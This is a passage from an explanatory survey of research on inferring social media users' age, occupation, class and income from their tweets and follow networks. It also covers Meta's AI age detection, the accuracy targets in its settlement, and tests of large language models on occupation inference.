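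Followed accounts may also go out of date more slowly than words. On political data collected several years earlier, the website-trained system scored 0.80 from followed accounts but 0.56 from words. Political topics change quickly, but old vocabulary is only part of the explanation, because those users also had at most 200 tweets each.

In this study and its first version, *Predicting the Demographics of Twitter Users from Website Traffic Data*, ten randomly chosen followed accounts gave 90 percent of the accuracy of 200. For gender, that would mean a score of about 0.68 instead of 0.75. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the ten accounts would provide only 70 percent of the improvement over guessing. The detailed results are somewhat better, with ten accounts coming within 5 percent of the full score. The ten also had to be among the 46,649 accounts for which the system had learned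 a weight, so ten personal friends with small followings would not help.

### Missing links and weak homophily

Most users have few labelled neighbours, even when the labelled set is very large. Quintana-Mathé's group had records for 1.1 million accounts, but only 368,745 followed ten or more others in the set. Random sampling can make this worse. Zheleva and Getoor picked Dogster profiles at random, and only 432 of the 2,632 had any links to others in the sample, so they did not report link-based results for that site. Tracing links outwards from a few starting users preserves more of the network but produces a less representative sample.

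Culotta's group did not test users who hide their links, so its scores do not apply to them. But hiding a friend list may not remove the evidence. On Facebook in 2009, a hidden friendship still appeared on the friend's public list, which is one way other people's disclosures can expose a user.

Hidden labels cause a different problem if one group hides them more often. Altenburger and Ugander assumed that people disclose their gender at random. If half of the 32 women in Ana's case had hidden their gender and all 18 men had stated theirs, the two-step vote would include 16 women and 18 men, and the answer would change to "male".

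Where homophily is weak, more links may not help. On Zheleva and Getoor's Facebook data, no method significantly outperformed the baseline for political views. Of the links between students, 40.3 percent joined people with the same views, compared with about 38 percent expected if friendships had formed at random. In Culotta's Twitter data, political preference was much easier to infer from the accounts users followed, so the usefulness of links depends on the network as well as the attribute. For occupation, it depends on how much people follow others in their line of work.

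A plain majority vote among the accounts a user follows can be wrong even when homophily is strong. Age has a large effect on whom people follow, but in the data from Quintana-Mathé and colleagues, people aged 30 to 49 were so numerous that they made up the largest share of followed accounts for every age group except the youngest. The vote would therefore tend to place a 60-year-old in the 30 to 49 band.

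## Estimating age

A vote among followed accounts produces an age band. An age estimate can also be an age in years or a life stage, such as school pupil, student or employee. In *How Old Do You Think I Am?*, Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues (2013) tried all three forms on Dutch Twitter users. Their program did better than people at each one, but both had trouble with older users.

### Bands, years and life stages

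Age bands work with any ordinary classifier, but their boundaries are arbitrary. Nguyen's group criticized the boundaries in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* as often ad hoc and dependent on the data set. Bands also discard information. If one band runs from 20 to 39, a correct prediction does not distinguish a student from the parent of a teenager. Most classifiers also ignore the order of the bands, so predicting an adjacent band counts the same as predicting a distant one, in both training and scoring.

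Predicting age in years avoids fixed boundaries between age bands, and researchers can still group the predictions into any bands they need afterwards. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé (2011) took this approach with three very different kinds of text in *Author Age Prediction from Text using Linear Regression*. However, the approach treats all years alike, even though a five-year error can mistake a schoolchild for a university student but makes little practical difference at 50. A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is, since 17 might mean "almost certainly 16 to 18" or "somewhere between 13 and 30".

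Life stages are closer than age in years to what the sociolinguist Penelope Eckert calls social age, which depends on life events. She distinguishes it from chronological age (years since birth) and biological age (physical maturity). Two 20-year-olds probably write differently if one is at university and the other has a job and a baby. But life stages overlap, since many students work, and a stage such as "employee" can last more than 40 years. Age limits and population statistics also require ages in years.

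All three approaches need users whose age is known, and such users are scarce on Twitter. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, cites estimates that age was available for 55 percent of bloggers but only 0.75 percent of Twitter users.

### TweetGenie

Nguyen's group sampled Dutch Twitter users in autumn 2012 and had annotators work out the ages of more than 3,000 of them from tweets, profiles and other sites such as Facebook. TIME's *Niiiiiiiiice* gives the example of a LinkedIn page showing that somebody left high school in 2002. Some of these ages are probably wrong by a year or two.

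*TweetGenie* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and Meder, 2014) describes a public website, based on this research, that the group launched in May 2013. A visitor entered the name of a Dutch account, and the program fetched its 200 most recent tweets. It then added up weights for single words and pairs of words, as a linear gender classifier does, except that the total was an age in years. Training minimized the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. Words typical of young users, such as "school", "haha" and "I", would tend to lower the predicted age, while "good morning" and "take care" would tend to raise it.

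The University of Twente announced that the program's age estimates were off by less than four years on average. The error was larger in public use. The site made 87,818 predictions in its first week, and visitors supplied what they said was the correct age for 17,034 users. The researchers checked 150 of these users' Twitter profiles and judged the feedback correct for 135, for whom the mean absolute error was 6.1 years. The researchers also picked another 50 users at random from the site's logs and labelled most of them themselves. The mean absolute error for this group was 6.18 years.

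They attribute the difference to age, because visitors entered a higher proportion of older users than a representative sample would contain. One person joked that they had become 13 years younger without plastic surgery.

The original figure was also low partly because the sample was young. Of 200 users the group drew at random from its test set, 121 were under 20 and only 32 were 40 or over, so a program could achieve a low average error mainly by estimating teenagers' ages well. The amount of text also matters. A similar program given only 20 to 40 tweets from each of those 200 users had a mean error of 6.1 years.

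### Why older users look younger

Language changes most while people are young. In *Age and gender?* (2013), Nguyen told the news agency AFP that the language of 15- and 20-year-old users differs more than that of 45- and 55-year-olds, and that language becomes more uniform from about 35.

Age is easier to estimate for younger people partly because a few years change their lives more. Most people leave school between 13 and 23, and many start work, while a person of 50 may have the same job as at 40. Sociolinguists have also found that people use the most standard language between about 30 and 55, when the pressure to conform at work is strongest. Retired people use more non-standard forms, so their writing may become distinctive again, but the Dutch data included too few of them to test this.

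Predictions shrink toward the middle because people of different ages can write alike. Suppose that people of 40, 50 and 60 are equally common and write in exactly the same way. A program that minimizes squared error will predict 50 for all of them, overestimating the age of the 40-year-olds by ten years and underestimating that of the 60-year-olds by ten.

The same thing happens, less severely, whenever the evidence is incomplete. Take a program whose predictions are right on average, so that the users it puts at 30 have a mean age of 30. If its predictions have a correlation of r with true age, then a straight line fitted to the results gives

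average predicted age = mean age + r² × (true age − mean age)

In the test on 200 Dutch users, the correlation (r) between predicted and actual age was 0.81, so predictions would on average be about 0.66 (r²) times as far from the mean as the actual ages. If the mean age were 24 (an invented figure), the program would estimate the age of 54-year-olds as 44 on average and that of 16-year-olds as 19. The estimates are pulled toward the average age in the training data, which may be far below middle age. Stretching the predictions away from that average would remove this bias but magnify the random errors.

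Gender can distort age estimates too. Older Dutch Twitter users were more often men and younger ones more often women, so a word that men of every age prefer would look like a sign of being older. *Computational Sociolinguistics* warns that studies of age can mislead if they do not control for gender.

### Ageing and generations

A 16-year-old in the 2012 sample differed from a 30-year-old in two ways. She was at an earlier stage of life, and she belonged to a later generation. People write about homework while they have homework, but they may keep the slang and emoticons of their youth for decades. Data from a single year cannot separate the two effects, because

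age = year of writing − year of birth

and the year of writing is the same for everyone.

Suppose that 40 percent of 16-year-olds and 10 percent of 30-year-olds used a certain emoticon in 2012 (invented figures). There are two simple possibilities for 2026:

| | Users aged 16 | Users aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40% | 10% |
| 2026, if the emoticon goes with being young | 40% | 10% |
| 2026, if it goes with a generation | Unknown | 40% |

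People who were 16 in 2012 are 30 in 2026. If they still use the emoticon they used as teenagers, a program trained in 2012 that relied on it would estimate their age as 16, which is 14 years too low. The 2012 data also contain no evidence about people who are 16 in 2026, because they were two at the time.

Predicting year of birth instead of age would fix this case but create the opposite problem. A program that had learned to associate "homework" with being born in 1996 would predict that birth year for schoolchildren in 2026. Real programs use some clues tied to age and others tied to birth year, so neither version stays accurate for long. Followed accounts can also mislead a program that predicts age if people stay loyal to the singers they liked at 16.

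Data from several years would help, but there is a third kind of change, since everyone on a platform may adopt a new habit at once. *Analyzing elderly behavior in social media through language use* looked at older Dutch Twitter users and did not find the changes in pronouns expected from earlier research. It suggests that users adapt to the language of the platform. Because age equals year of writing minus year of birth, even many years of data cannot show how much each of the three contributes to a steady trend without further assumptions.

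### How Meta looks for teenagers

An average error of four years is far too large for enforcing an age limit. If errors of that average size followed a bell curve, a program would have to predict an age of about 26 for there to be a 95 percent chance that the user was at least 18. To enforce a limit, platforms need to use the better evidence they have.

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, describes its methods in *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026). To find children under 13, its software analyses posts, comments, biographies and captions for clues such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. It also scans photos and videos for visual signs of age. Meta says this is not facial recognition. In July 2026 it added a correction saying the software does not use biometric data to decide whether a person is underage.

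A related system looks for teenagers who have registered as adults. According to *Meta is ramping up its AI-driven age detection*, its signals have included messages from friends, such as "happy 16th birthday", and patterns in what users watch and like, because people of the same age often respond to content in similar ways. Either signal can reveal the age of a teenager who never mentions it.

Meta first used this system on Instagram in the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain, then in the European Union and Brazil. On 9 November 2026 it announced a worldwide expansion on Instagram, as Husain reports in *Instagram to use AI to detect teens hiding their age*. Meta is also extending the technology on Facebook and plans to start using similar technology on Threads before the end of the year.

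The system moves accounts it classifies as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds into Teen Accounts, regardless of the birthday given at registration. Teen Accounts are private by default, accept messages only from people the user follows, and restrict sensitive content, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Testing AI That Can Catch Teenagers*. In the United States, a settlement will add a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

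Adults the system mistakes for teenagers face the same restrictions until they correct the mistake. Meta requires anyone changing their listed age from under 18 to over 18 to show an identity document or let the company Yoti estimate their age from their face. A misclassified adult presumably has the same choice. If Meta suspects someone is under 13, it deactivates their account and deletes it unless they prove their age.

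Some clues to a user's age could easily be about someone else. DW's *How Meta wants to profile 13-year-olds on Insta, Facebook* (2026) jokes about age being judged by the number of candles on a birthday cake. A mother who posts about her son's tenth birthday and his school grade gives much the same clues as a ten-year-old would.

### False alarms

Meta says it has moved millions of accounts into Teen Accounts, but it has not published what share of teenagers posing as adults it finds or what share of adults it mistakes for teenagers. Without those two rates, the total is little help in judging how accurately Meta estimates age.

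Consider a million accounts that have declared an adult age, of which 2 percent belong to teenagers. Suppose that the system catches 80 percent of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults (all invented figures):

| | Teenagers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Flagged | 16,000 | 49,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 931,000 |

Three-quarters of the 65,000 flagged accounts belong to adults. Most flagged accounts would belong to teenagers only if the system flagged fewer than about 1.6 percent of adults.

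Most of the false alarms would probably be young adults. Nguyen's program once classified a 24-year-old as 17 because the user wrote like a teenager. If 100,000 of the adults in the example are aged 18 to 21 and the system flags 30 percent of them, they make up 30,000 of the 49,000 false alarms. The false alarm rate for older adults is then about 2 percent.

### Accuracy targets and the laws behind them

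The most detailed public accuracy figures are targets, not results. In August 2026 Meta settled child-safety claims with 51 attorneys general of US states and territories, while denying the allegations. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta has a year to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* gives the maximum share of teenagers whom Meta may take for adults:

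| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial methods, within a year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own methods, first year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own methods, second year | 5% | 10% |

The agreement calls these errors "false positives", because it treats "adult" as the positive answer. In the example with a million accounts, they are the 4,000 missed teenagers. The ceilings do not limit the opposite error, which is the 49,000 adults wrongly flagged as teenagers. Meta therefore has a reason to flag more doubtful cases, since doing so lowers the error rate that the agreement limits, even though it raises the other.

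The ceilings may also be easier to meet than they look, because they exclude teenagers who get around the checks and apply to users aged 13 to 17 in general. Suppose 800 of 1,000 teenagers gave their true age and 200 registered as adults. If the 800 count as correctly identified, Meta could miss 80 of the 200 and report an error rate of 8 percent, despite missing 40 percent of those who lied.

An accredited third party must test the methods every year, and an independent auditor will report to a committee of attorneys general. Regulators may therefore see results that the public does not.

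Several laws add to the pressure:

- Australia's Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024 has required platforms since December 2025 to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Platforms there have to distinguish 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, which is much harder than distinguishing teenagers from the middle-aged.
- New York's SAFE for Kids Act has rules, due to take effect in January 2027, that set error limits for five age bands. These run from 0.1 percent for children of seven and under to 15 percent for 17-year-olds.
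- The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13. Finding those children may itself require such data, so the attorneys general gave up certain claims over data that Meta uses only to detect and remove them.

### The case for age detection and the objections

The child-protection argument for estimating age is that anyone can enter a false birthday, and limits on who can contact teenagers don't protect a 14-year-old whom the platform believes to be 30. Mistaking an adult for a teenager also does less harm than missing a teenager, because the adult can usually correct the mistake by proving his or her age, while the teenager remains open to messages from strangers. On this view, protecting 16,000 teenagers may justify inconveniencing 49,000 adults.

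Meta has also reported that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 kept the protected settings on Instagram. This suggests that most tolerate them, although the teenagers who dislike them most may register as adults.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the restrictions help and how easily adults can escape them. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Fortune (2026), objects that the settlement will subject all users to "invasive age assurance" and limit children's access regardless of their individual needs. A two-hour limit, for example, may protect some teenagers from compulsive use but cut others off from friends.

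Correcting a mistake also requires more personal data. When an estimate is inconclusive, a user may have to show an identity document, which some adults and many teenagers lack. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that collecting more information from users of all ages exposes them to data breaches and government requests. In 2025, Discord said that a breach at an outside company may have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, which the company used to review appeals about age. Meta's settlement requires prompt deletion of most data from age checks, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

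Meta would prefer app stores to verify age once and pass the result to every app. That could spare people repeated checks, but would also shift much of the work and the blame for errors from Meta to companies such as Apple and Google. The stores would still need a document or an estimate to establish anyone's age, including that of adults who never use social media.

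## Estimating occupation, class and income

Identity documents can prove a person's age but seldom show their occupation, so researchers usually start with job titles that users write themselves. They then use official tables to convert each title into a social class or an average income. Any mistake in reading the title carries over to the class and the income.

### From a job title to a class

The UK's Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) groups jobs by the skills they require and the work they involve. Its 2010 version has nine major groups, from managers (1) to elementary occupations such as shelf stacking (9). These divide into 25 sub-major groups, 90 minor groups and 369 unit groups, and each level adds a digit to the code. For example, hairdressers are in minor group 622, within major group 6 (caring, leisure and other services).

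Tables from the Office for National Statistics link these codes to the government's standard measure of class, which runs from class 1 (higher managers and professionals) to class 7 (routine jobs), with class 8 for people who have never worked or are long-term unemployed. The full measure also depends on whether people are self-employed and how large their employer is. Profiles rarely include either, so researchers use a simplified version based only on occupation. For income, an official earnings survey gives the average pay in each minor group. In 2013 it was £10,793 a year for hairdressers and £53,679 for conservation and environment professionals.

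In *Who Tweets?* (2015), Sloan, Morgan and colleagues automated the first step. Their tool searched the profile descriptions of UK users for any of the 28,019 job titles in the SOC list. If a description contained several titles, the tool used the first, and it matched longer titles before shorter ones, so "landscape gardener" took precedence over "gardener". The choice can change which class a user is assigned, because "gardener" alone could refer to three SOC codes, each in a different class.

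### Hobbies, jokes and surnames

The list includes many old or rare jobs whose names now usually mean something else. A "devil" was a printer's apprentice, but on Twitter the word is more likely to refer to the Cardiff Devils ice hockey team. The tool could also classify a "Doctor Who fan" as a doctor, a "father of two" as a priest and anyone called Smith as a metalworker. Sloan and colleagues added rules for such cases as they found them. Jokes are harder to handle. They give the example "I'm a dancer trapped in the body of a software engineer", which the first-title rule would classify as a dancer.

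The tool assigned an occupation to 32,032 users, and three of the researchers checked a random 1,000. All three accepted 578 assignments and rejected 241, and they disagreed about the other 181. The tool was right for between 58 and 76 percent of users in the sample, depending on how the disputed cases are counted. The words "member", "head" and "supporter" caused the most errors.

All three checkers rejected almost half of the assignments to classes 6 and 7, where "owner", "page" and "support" count as job titles, and 32 percent of those to class 1. The group still considers the tool effective for class 1, because the class's share of users hardly changed after the check. But a class can keep its share even if many of its members were misclassified, as long as the other classes lose members too.

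In class 2, which includes actors, artists and singers, the checkers rejected only 8 percent. This low rate is weak evidence of accuracy because the checkers saw only the profile description, where an amateur photographer may write "photographer" just as a professional would.

Class 2 was about twice as common among the Twitter users as in the 2011 census. Of the 578 accepted users, 23 were classed as actors, 20 as artists and 20 as writers. Some were probably describing hobbies, but people in creative jobs may also be more likely to use Twitter, or to state their job there, because they use it to promote their work.

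Surveys suggest that both explanations are partly right. *Enhancing public health response* cites the British Social Attitudes Survey of 2015, in which UK Twitter users were more likely than average to have managerial, administrative or professional jobs. But a 2014 Ipsos MORI survey put 33 percent of UK Twitter users in the top social grade, AB, whereas Sloan's tool put 55.7 percent in classes 1 and 2. The two groupings are similar but not identical, which may explain part of the gap.

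Such errors matter less when researchers only compare two groups of users. *Who Tweets with Their Location?* used the tool to compare the classes of people who did and did not share their location, assuming that job titles were misread equally often in both groups. It warns against using the tool outside the UK.

Some people state their job in a tweet instead of their profile. Searching for "I am a" or "I'm a" followed by a job title finds many of them, but it also returns film quotations and jokes. Possessives such as "my patients" for a doctor or "my salon" for a hairdresser are weaker clues, because someone who writes "my salon" may be a customer.

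### Occupational class from tweets

The 2015 occupation study by Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues tested whether people's tweets reveal their jobs. The group searched Twitter for SOC job titles and read the profiles, discarding about half of the accounts because they belonged to companies or did not show that the person had the job. The remaining 5,191 users covered 55 minor groups and all nine major groups. The group excluded profile descriptions from the classifier's input because they stated the users' jobs.

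The vocabulary had 71,555 words, far too many for so few users, so the group combined words into topics. It first used word2vec, a program that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A second program used these lists to sort the words into 200 clusters, and each user's features were the amounts of their text that came from each cluster. Two nurses can then have similar features even if one writes about "patients" and the other about "surgery".

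The most accurate classifier was a Gaussian process, which assumes that people who write about similar things are likely to be in the same class. When it classifies a new user, the training users most similar to that person have the most influence. It measures the similarity of two users, x and x′, as

k(x, x′) = σ² exp[ −Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ÷ (2lᵢ²) ]

Here xᵢ is how much user x writes about topic i, σ² sets the overall scale, and lᵢ is the topic's lengthscale, which the program learns from the training data. Suppose σ² is 1 and two users differ by one unit on a single topic. If that topic's lengthscale is 1, their similarity is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. If the lengthscale is 5, their similarity is 0.98, so the difference has little effect. Topics with short lengthscales are therefore the most useful for telling classes apart.

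The group trained nine Gaussian process classifiers, one to separate each class from all the others. Each classifier converts a user's score into a probability, and the group assigned the user to the class with the highest probability. Unlike a linear classifier, a Gaussian process can learn that some interest in a topic is informative but further tweets about it add nothing.

The table shows accuracy in percent on users whom the group had kept out of training:

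| Features | Logistic regression (linear) | Support vector machine (non-linear) | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the largest class) | 34.4 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Sum of the word2vec lists | 42.5 | 49.0 | 48.4 |
| 30 word clusters | 40.0 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| 200 word clusters | 46.9 | 51.7 | 52.7 |

The test set contained about 519 people, so the Gaussian process classified only about five more of them correctly than the support vector machine did. The main advantage of the Gaussian process is that its lengthscales show which topics matter.

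The classifier's mistakes were mostly between neighbouring classes. It often misclassified administrative workers (class 4) as professionals or associate professionals (classes 2 and 3), which include similar jobs.

Accuracy fell to 33.9 percent with the 22 sub-major groups and 29.2 percent with the 55 minor groups, but the baselines fell faster, to 15.6 and 3.4 percent. At the finest level, the classifier was right more than eight times as often as the baseline. This makes sense if particular kinds of work have their own vocabulary, since the major group for professionals combines engineers with doctors.

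### Topics that separate the classes

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues compared managers and professionals (classes 1 and 2) with workers in services, sales, machine operation and elementary jobs (classes 6 to 9). The table gives each topic's average share of a user's text, in parts per thousand:

| Topic | Classes 1–2 | Classes 6–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | 5.15 | 1.41 |
| Software engineering | 6.31 | 2.54 |
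| Higher education | 6.04 | 2.56 |
| Politics | 2.14 | 1.06 |
| Football | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Beauty care | 1.40 | 2.24 |
| Stretched words ("yaaay") | 1.90 | 3.78 |

Some of these differences come directly from people's jobs. Software engineers write about software, and class 1 includes elected politicians. Politicians alone do not explain the pattern for politics, though, because the group found that interest in it increased with skill level across the whole range of classes. Other differences, such as the stretched spellings, seem to reflect how formally people write.

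The differences may be smaller among users who do not state a job in their profile, since they probably tweet less about work. *Location, Occupation, and Semantics based Socioeconomic Status Inference on Twitter* (2019) raises the same concern about research that links language to income.

Taking labels from another site avoids the dependence on Twitter profiles but introduces a different selection problem. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *What the Language You Tweet Says About Your Occupation*, took occupation labels from users' LinkedIn pages. They derived eight categories, including marketing, software engineering and design, but none that would fit a van driver or a bartender. They found that language predicted a user's category well.

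### Incomes that nobody observed

In *Studying User Income through Language, Behaviour and Affect in Social Media*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Volkova and colleagues predicted the incomes of the same 5,191 people. They did not know what anyone earned, so they assigned each person the average UK pay for his or her occupational minor group. An apprentice hairdresser and the owner of a busy salon would both be assigned £10,793. The researchers also did not check where users lived, so a hairdresser in Texas would be assigned the same amount.

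The best model combined topics, profile statistics, emotions and guesses about users' demographics. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.633 with the assigned incomes and a mean absolute error of £9,535, on an average income of about £32,500. A linear model with only eight profile statistics, such as follower counts, had a correlation of 0.205 and an error of £11,460. The best model's error was only 17 percent lower, despite its much higher correlation.

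Users with higher assigned incomes had more followers and wrote more about politics, charities and business. Those with lower assigned incomes tweeted more often, swore more and expressed more positive and negative emotion, but fear was more common in the tweets of users with higher assigned incomes.

The researchers assigned women and men in the same minor group the same income, so their results provide no evidence about unequal pay for the same work. Users whom a program classified as women had 79.3 percent of the average income of those it classified as men, which the researchers present as agreement with the known pay gap. This difference can only come from the jobs users held or from errors in guessing their gender. Similarly, the higher incomes of older users cannot reflect pay rises within a job.

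Individual incomes are probably harder to predict than occupational averages. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used Facebook likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans. The correlation between predicted and actual income was up to 0.43. That corresponds to about 18 percent of the variation in income, compared with 40 percent in the Twitter study. The two studies used different platforms and people, but a lower figure would be expected when the predictions must also capture income differences within the same job.

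### Three levels of status

*Assessing Socioeconomic Status of Twitter Users* (Ghazouani, Lancieri and colleagues, 2019) lists education, occupation, income and wealth among the usual measures of socioeconomic status. Studies of Twitter often use occupation alone because the other facts are harder to obtain.

In *Inferring the Socioeconomic Status of Social Media Users*, Lampos, Aletras and colleagues (2016) studied 1,342 UK users. They found job titles in profile descriptions, checked them by hand, and used the official tables to label 710 people as upper, 318 as middle and 314 as lower status. A Gaussian process classified 75 percent correctly, compared with 72 percent for logistic regression and 53 percent for always answering "upper". Its accuracy rose to 82 percent when the middle and lower groups were combined. People in the middle group were the hardest to classify, and errors were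 common for photographers, bar staff and professional sports players.

These scores may depend heavily on job titles. The classifier's features included words from the profile description, the same field that supplied the labels, and the paper does not mention removing the titles. The 2015 occupation study avoided this problem, so its lower accuracy is better evidence of how much tweets reveal about occupation.

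Another approach infers status from where people live. *When dialects collide* started with about 4.5 million users who had posted geotagged tweets from Great Britain, and assigned them status by area of residence. This method includes people who never mention a job, but leaves out those who do not share their location. It also classifies a student renting a room in an expensive district as affluent.

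### Occupation in the follow graph

People in the same line of work tend to follow each other. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Social Status via Social Networks*, measured this on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. They sorted 10,582 users into broad groups from an international classification of occupations, and also recorded universities and regions. The table shows how often two users had the same one, in percent:

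| Pair of users | Occupation group | University | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each other | 48.3 | 13.5 | 53.0 |
| One follows the other | 46.8 | 7.5 | 38.1 |
| Not connected | 28.7 | 1.8 | 24.0 |

Users who follow each other are about 1.7 times as likely to share an occupation group and 7.5 times as likely to share a university. One-way links are almost as informative about occupation as mutual ones, perhaps because people follow prominent members of their profession who do not follow them back. More than half of connected pairs worked in different groups, so a single link is weak evidence of occupation. The labelled users had all verified their identity with the site. Verified users tend to be popular and influential, and ordinary users may choose whom to follow differently.

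Aletras and Chamberlain (2018), in *Predicting Twitter User Socioeconomic Attributes with Network and Language Information*, tested how well follow links predict occupation on Twitter. They used 4,625 of the 5,191 users from the earlier studies because the other accounts were no longer available. From each account in the network, their program followed links at random for 80 steps and recorded the accounts it passed through. It then treated these sequences like sentences and used the word2vec method to give each account a list of 32 numbers. Accounts with similar surroundings in the network get similar lists, just as words from similar contexts do.

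The network alone gave 50.4 percent accuracy for the nine classes, compared with 49.6 percent for topics on the same users and 35.0 percent for always choosing the largest class. Combining the network with topics raised accuracy to 52.0 percent. For income, the network's mean error was £9,048, compared with £9,528 for topics.

The network method also works for people who never post, and it does not require them to follow their colleagues. Two nurses who have no contact with each other can get similar lists because both follow the same nursing magazine.

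### What language models change

LLMs can estimate occupation without any labelled users to learn from. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, gave several models 50 tweets from each of 383 verified Twitter users, without their profile descriptions. The models had to choose from a list of 18 broad or 38 narrower groups based on the US occupational classification. The researchers had assigned the correct answers after reading the users' profiles and tweets. Accuracy was as follows:

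| Method | 18 groups (%) | 38 groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.3 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.3 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 35.8 | 2.6 |
| BART (older language model), trained on a fifth of the users | 70.1 | 50.7 |
| Word clusters and Gaussian process (2015 method) | 22.1 | 13.0 |

The gap between Gemini and the 2015 method exaggerates the progress, because that method had about 4,150 training users in the original study, while this comparison had only 383 users in total. BART, a much smaller model from 2019, beat GPT-4o on the broad groups after training on fewer than 80 users. The results also lack a baseline for always choosing the most common group, which could be high among verified accounts. All four LLMs date from 2024, though, and current models may well do better.

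Some of the errors come from the list of groups, which has separate entries for "Management Occupations" and "Management, Business, and Financial Occupations", so two reasonable people could label the same manager differently. Llama's very low score on the narrower groups may partly reflect a failure to follow instructions, since in one published example it answered "Public Service", which was not on the list.

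In that example, the user had tweeted about being a certified emergency manager, and Gemini chose the correct group, "Other Protective Service Workers". GPT-4o chose social and community work, apparently because of hashtags about self-care, and DeepSeek chose firefighting. The tweets revealed the user's job even though the profile description was hidden, so the test partly measured whether a model noticed a plain statement among 50 tweets.

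Many people don't state their occupation or income. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand for *Beyond Memorization* and recorded only 79 occupations and 53 incomes, compared with 311 labels for sex.

LLMs can also help code job titles, the step where Sloan's tool made its mistakes. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) used them to sort jobs from online résumés into more than 1,000 detailed occupations. A model that uses the whole phrase should not classify a "Doctor Who fan" as a doctor, but it still cannot determine whether someone who writes only "photographer" makes a living from photography.

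There is less evidence about income. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* asked models for a broad socioeconomic level rather than an income figure. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that both LLMs and human judges struggled to infer income from the advertisements people had seen. A Gemini model was 62.5 percent accurate on employment status, but always answering "employed full-time" would have been 56.7 percent accurate.

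## Neural networks and large language models

A program that counts words has to learn separate weights for "guy" and "man", although they mean much the same. It also counts "bank" the same way whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. Neural language models reduce both problems because they learn how words are used from large amounts of unlabelled text before learning to predict an attribute.

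### From words to sentences

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, such as the lists word2vec produced for the 2015 occupation study. Word2vec gives each word one list, so "bank" has the same numbers in every sentence. BERT, a neural network released in 2018, processes a sentence as a whole and can give "bank" different numbers when it means the side of a river than when it means a financial institution.

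In *A Comparative Analysis of Classic and Deep Learning Models*, Liu, Singh and Mneimneh (2021) tested both kinds of model on 14,315 Twitter accounts whose owners' age and gender appear in Wikidata. They collected 8.8 million tweets from these accounts. They balanced the categories for training and testing, so random guessing would score about 0.5 with two categories and 0.33 with three. Every method used tweets, profile descriptions and 16 account statistics.

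One version used embeddings from a BERT model with extra training on about a million pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. This brought sentences with the same meaning closer together. The similarity between "No, I don't know" and "I do not know" rose from 0.753 to 0.955. The last version added attention, a set of learned weights that controls how much the description and the tweets each contribute. The F1 scores were:

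| Method | Gender | Age, two bands | Age, three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single words | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression, words and pairs | 0.836 | 0.821 | 0.685 |
| Word embeddings | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.680 |
| BERT sentence embeddings | 0.869 | 0.837 | 0.683 |
| BERT with sentence-pair training | 0.872 | 0.826 | 0.676 |
| The same, with attention | 0.905 | 0.839 | 0.711 |

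Word embeddings were hardly better than word counts. Sentence embeddings with attention added about seven points for gender but only two or three for age. Liu and colleagues conclude that a simple model is good enough for age.

The neural networks' gain in predicting gender may come partly from how the researchers prepared the text. They removed stop words (very common words such as "the") for the word-count models but kept them for the neural networks. Schwartz's group had found that articles are a strong sign of a male writer, so the word-count models lost some useful evidence.

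Tweets mattered far more than the rest of the data. Without them, the gender score of the version with sentence-pair training fell from 0.872 to 0.706, while removing the descriptions or the statistics lowered it by less than 0.01.

### Fine-tuning on Italian users

Liu's group used its labelled Twitter users only to train a small network on top of BERT's output. Fine-tuning on labelled users also adjusts the language model itself. Lupo, Bose and colleagues (2024) did this in *DADIT* with about 20,000 Italian Twitter users and 30 million tweets.

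The researchers started from the followers of 802 Italian politicians and parties and obtained tweets for 2.1 million users. Italian first names nearly always indicate gender, so they could label the gender of 1.3 million users from a list of names. They could label age for only 33,000 users, based on statements of age or year of birth. The data set consists of the users with both labels. Annotators checked random samples and accepted over 99 percent of the gender labels and 94 to 97 percent of the age labels. The researchers removed users from the test set if their labels were judged wrong, which left 1,119 users.

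The researchers wanted to know how well programs classify users who give no obvious clue, so they withheld names and masked statements of age. They fine-tuned XLM, a multilingual model that had already been trained on tweets, and gave it each user's description and as many recent tweets as would fit. They compared it with M3, the profile-based system from Wang's group, and with two LLMs that had no fine-tuning for the task. One of these, GPT-3.5, received a few labelled examples with each question. The age bands were the four that M3 uses. Scores are in percent, and F1 is the average across categories:

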